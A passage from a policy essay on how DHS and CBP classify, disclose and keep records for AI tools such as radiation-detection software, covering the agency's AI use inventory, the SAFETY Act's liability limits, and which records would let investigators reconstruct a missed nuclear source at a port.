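The American rules depend on agencies classifying their own systems, and DHS publishes some of the results in an inventory of its AI uses. In January 2026 the inventory contained 238 uses, 83 of them at CBP, according to Nextgov. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS classed 51 of the active uses as high-impact and 108 as not. DHS classed another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", usually because the tool only supported a decision. It therefore exempted nearly half of the 97 uses it had either classed as or presumed to be high-impact.

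FedScoop and Nextgov mention facial recognition, translation and the screening of job applicants, but no radiation-detection software. They describe only some of the inventory's entries, so this doesn't show that ERNIE is missing or how DHS would class it. If ERNIE is missing, the reason would be unclear. The inventory covers only "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, according to the *Glossary* of a website for exploring it, and CBP could reasonably consider ERNIE sensitive. CBP might also have decided that ERNIE wasn't AI, or forgotten to list it. DHS has made both kinds of mistake. Nextgov reports that the department's inspector general found 66 uses that DHS had at first left out, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that one of the two cybersecurity tools in an earlier inventory wasn't AI. DHS has since expanded its review of the entries.

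An inventory entry may also contain little information about performance. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) analysed the 198 uses in the 2024 inventory. In 90% of cases, DHS did not answer three important questions, including those on adverse impacts and appeals. DHS provided information about how it measured performance for only 16% of the tools built by contractors.

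DHS updated the inventory in July 2026, more than three months after OMB's deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason, and deleted its earlier list of safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled a licence-plate tool as a pilot, although DHS had said it became operational in September 2025, and also removed the tool's safeguard information. DHS handled some other changes better, explaining why it had downgraded a database of visa records and raising one airport screening tool to high-impact.

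These changes concern other kinds of software, but radiation software would go through the same process. A lower label reduces the duties and, in CBP's case, also removed the information outsiders would need to challenge the label. The government's personnel office, like DHS, reads the high-impact class narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the office thinks some uses of AI in hiring probably fall outside the class.

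A better precedent is a Coast Guard tool, retired in the July update, that detects people in distress in the water. DHS had classed it as high-impact. Its main danger is that it will miss someone, a risk that has little to do with civil rights. By the same reasoning, DHS should class a program that clears trucks at a port as high-impact.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

There is a good argument for leaving some things out of a public inventory. A table of miss rates by material, shielding and speed, or the alarm settings of a particular port, would help a smuggler more than a voter. Even a list of software versions could help a smuggler if one version had a known weakness.

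But secrecy also protects an agency whose software works badly. DHS could name each program and the office that accepts the risk, and publish the number of nuisance alarms, without revealing much sensitive information. It could also state when an outside body last tested detection and whether the program did at least as well as the system it replaced. A yes or no to that last question would help citizens and legislators far more than smugglers.

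GAO's reviews of the spectroscopic portals are good evidence that reviewers can criticise detection equipment in public without revealing how to defeat it. GAO criticised both the tests and the portals' performance without publishing that information.

People with security clearance should see the rest. The inspector general, GAO, congressional committees and a laboratory that did not develop the software could examine the miss rates and the safeguards in full. The EU's AI Act is a partial model. It requires high-risk systems for law enforcement and border control to be registered in a section of the EU's database that only certain authorities can open.

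DHS should choose its public measures before it knows the results, because an agency that can choose afterwards will be tempted to publish only those with good results. DHS also needs a clear target. GAO found in 2025 that CBP had not clearly defined every performance measure for its large X-ray scanners, and without clear definitions, nobody can tell whether a system has failed.

### Liability after an attack

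Suppose instead that someone in the invented case uses the stolen source in an attack, and the victims sue the company that sold the identifier. The SAFETY Act, a 2002 US law, may limit the damages they can recover. Congress passed it because companies feared that a single attack could bankrupt them if their security products failed.

According to DHS's *Approved Technologies*, the Act provides two levels of protection, Designation and Certification. With a Designation, the seller's liability can't exceed the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to carry, and courts can't award punitive damages. If the attack caused $2 billion in damage and the required insurance was $100 million (both figures are invented), the seller would owe at most 5% of the damage. With a Certification, the law also presumes that the seller has a defence normally available to government contractors. To overcome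 that presumption, victims must show that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it gave DHS information about the product. Both levels apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that the event was an act of terrorism, so neither would apply if workers merely found the source in a warehouse.

Several radiation detectors have had this protection. ORTEC (2006) announced a Designation for its handheld germanium identifiers, and DHS's list includes the following approvals.

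| Product | Approved | Expired |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra's Advanced Spectroscopic Portal | April 2007 | May 2012 |
| Bruker's portable chemical and radiation detector | January 2008 | February 2013 |
| Textron's radiation monitor, including a portal version | February 2008 | March 2013 |
| Thermo Eberline's Advanced Spectroscopic Portal | March 2009 | April 2014 |
| L-3's mobile detector for cargo containers | September 2014 | August 2019 |

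The protection Decision Sciences received for its scanner was a temporary form meant for products still being tested (MarineLink's *DSIC Earns Homeland Security SAFETY Act Designation*). Sellers can renew their approvals or apply for new products, so some radiation detectors may have protection in late 2026 even if earlier approvals have expired. Trained software can qualify, and in November 2025 DHS approved a deep-learning program that looks for guns in security video.

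The argument for the Act is that a detector whose maker can't get insurance may never reach a port. The argument against it is that it limits liability for the failure a nuclear detector exists to prevent, so the seller has less financial reason to look for rare misses. DHS's review before approval is meant to make up for this, but the history of the spectroscopic portals raises doubts about how well it does. DHS approved Canberra's version in April 2007, just after the flawed Nevada tests, and wrote in its list that the portal could "discriminate innocent radiating materials from dangerous nuclear materials". Yet no Secretary ever certified the spectroscopic portals for full-scale purchase. Approval and certification have different legal tests, so DHS didn't strictly contradict itself. But if a portal had missed a source, the Act could have capped victims' claims even though DHS had never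 found the portals good enough for full deployment.

Under DHS's rules, the protection ends if the seller changes the product in a way that could significantly reduce its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a neural network may improve its average accuracy but make it less accurate on one material, so the seller would need to test each new version on every important material to know whether the protection still holds.

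Victims might instead sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for federal employees' negligence but not for decisions that involve a policy judgement. Balancing specialists' workload against missed threats would probably count as such a decision. An officer who skips a mandatory step has made no policy judgement, so a court could hear that claim, although the defendant would be the government, not the officer. As in the pattern Elish describes, courts may therefore scrutinize a careless inspection far more closely than a badly chosen review level, even if the review level let through many more sources.

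### Records for reconstructing a decision

Whether anyone can assign responsibility fairly depends on what the agency kept. An investigator of the invented miss would need at least five records.

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Raw spectrum, with the background and calibration measurements | Whether the data contained evidence of the source, and whether the detector was working |
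| Software version, including the network's weights | Which network produced the answer, and whether it gives the same answer again |
| Threshold, with the name of whoever set it and the reason | Whether another setting would have sent the spectrum to a specialist |
| Output, including the confidence and what the screen displayed | What the officer had reason to believe |
| Human action, with times | Whether the officer took a second measurement or made a call |

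The investigator could run the stored network on the stored spectrum and check that it again reports potassium with 93% confidence. Raising the review level to 95% would show that the official's change kept the spectrum from a specialist, but not that a specialist would have spotted the source. To test that, the investigator could mix the spectrum with 50 harmless ones and give the set to ten specialists who don't know the case, since anyone who knows the outcome will find the warning signs easier to see. If eight of the ten identify the source, the lower review level probably caused the miss. If only one does, the source would probably have got through anyway, and the investigator should look more closely at the detector and the measurement.

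Keeping such records is cheap. CBP handles about 370,000 vehicles and pieces of cargo a day. At a generous 100 kB per portal scan, the records would take up 37 GB a day, or 13.5 TB a year, which fits on one large hard drive. CBP should also keep scans of trucks that caused no alarm, because if the portal software misses a source, the scan is the only trace of it.

The law doesn't clearly require CBP to keep the scans of trucks that software clears. In *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, Graham (2026) reported in August on the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. The guidance treats models written for an agency as federal records, and outputs and audit trails as likely records if the agency saves them and uses them for official business. The common uses it describes are chatbot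 tasks, such as drafting and summarising documents, and it doesn't mention sensors. CBP could reasonably classify the scan of a cleared truck as an "intermediary" record, which it may destroy once it has created the next record in the process. But the Act also requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, and letting a truck in is CBP's decision even when software makes it automatically. The National Archives could resolve this by stating that scans behind automatic clearances are records and setting how long agencies must keep them.

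That period should be years. The EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but in the invented case workers found the source after eight months. For cargo, the agency can store the container number with the scan. For people, it should store identities separately from spectra and delete the identities early, as patients' privacy requires, even though this will make some investigations harder.

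An office outside CBP should hold a copy of each port's alarm settings. The January inventory was still available for comparison, so FedScoop could report that CBP had deleted its earlier safeguard entries. Nobody outside the government could check a port's alarm settings in the same way.

The officer's actions are the easiest to record because the identifier can log every button press, while officials usually choose a setting in meetings and emails. An agency that logs only the inspection area will have a minute-by-minute account of what the officer did but almost nothing about why the review level changed. Its next inquiry will then blame the officer. The software should not accept a new setting until an official has entered a name, a reason and the expected effect on missed detections.
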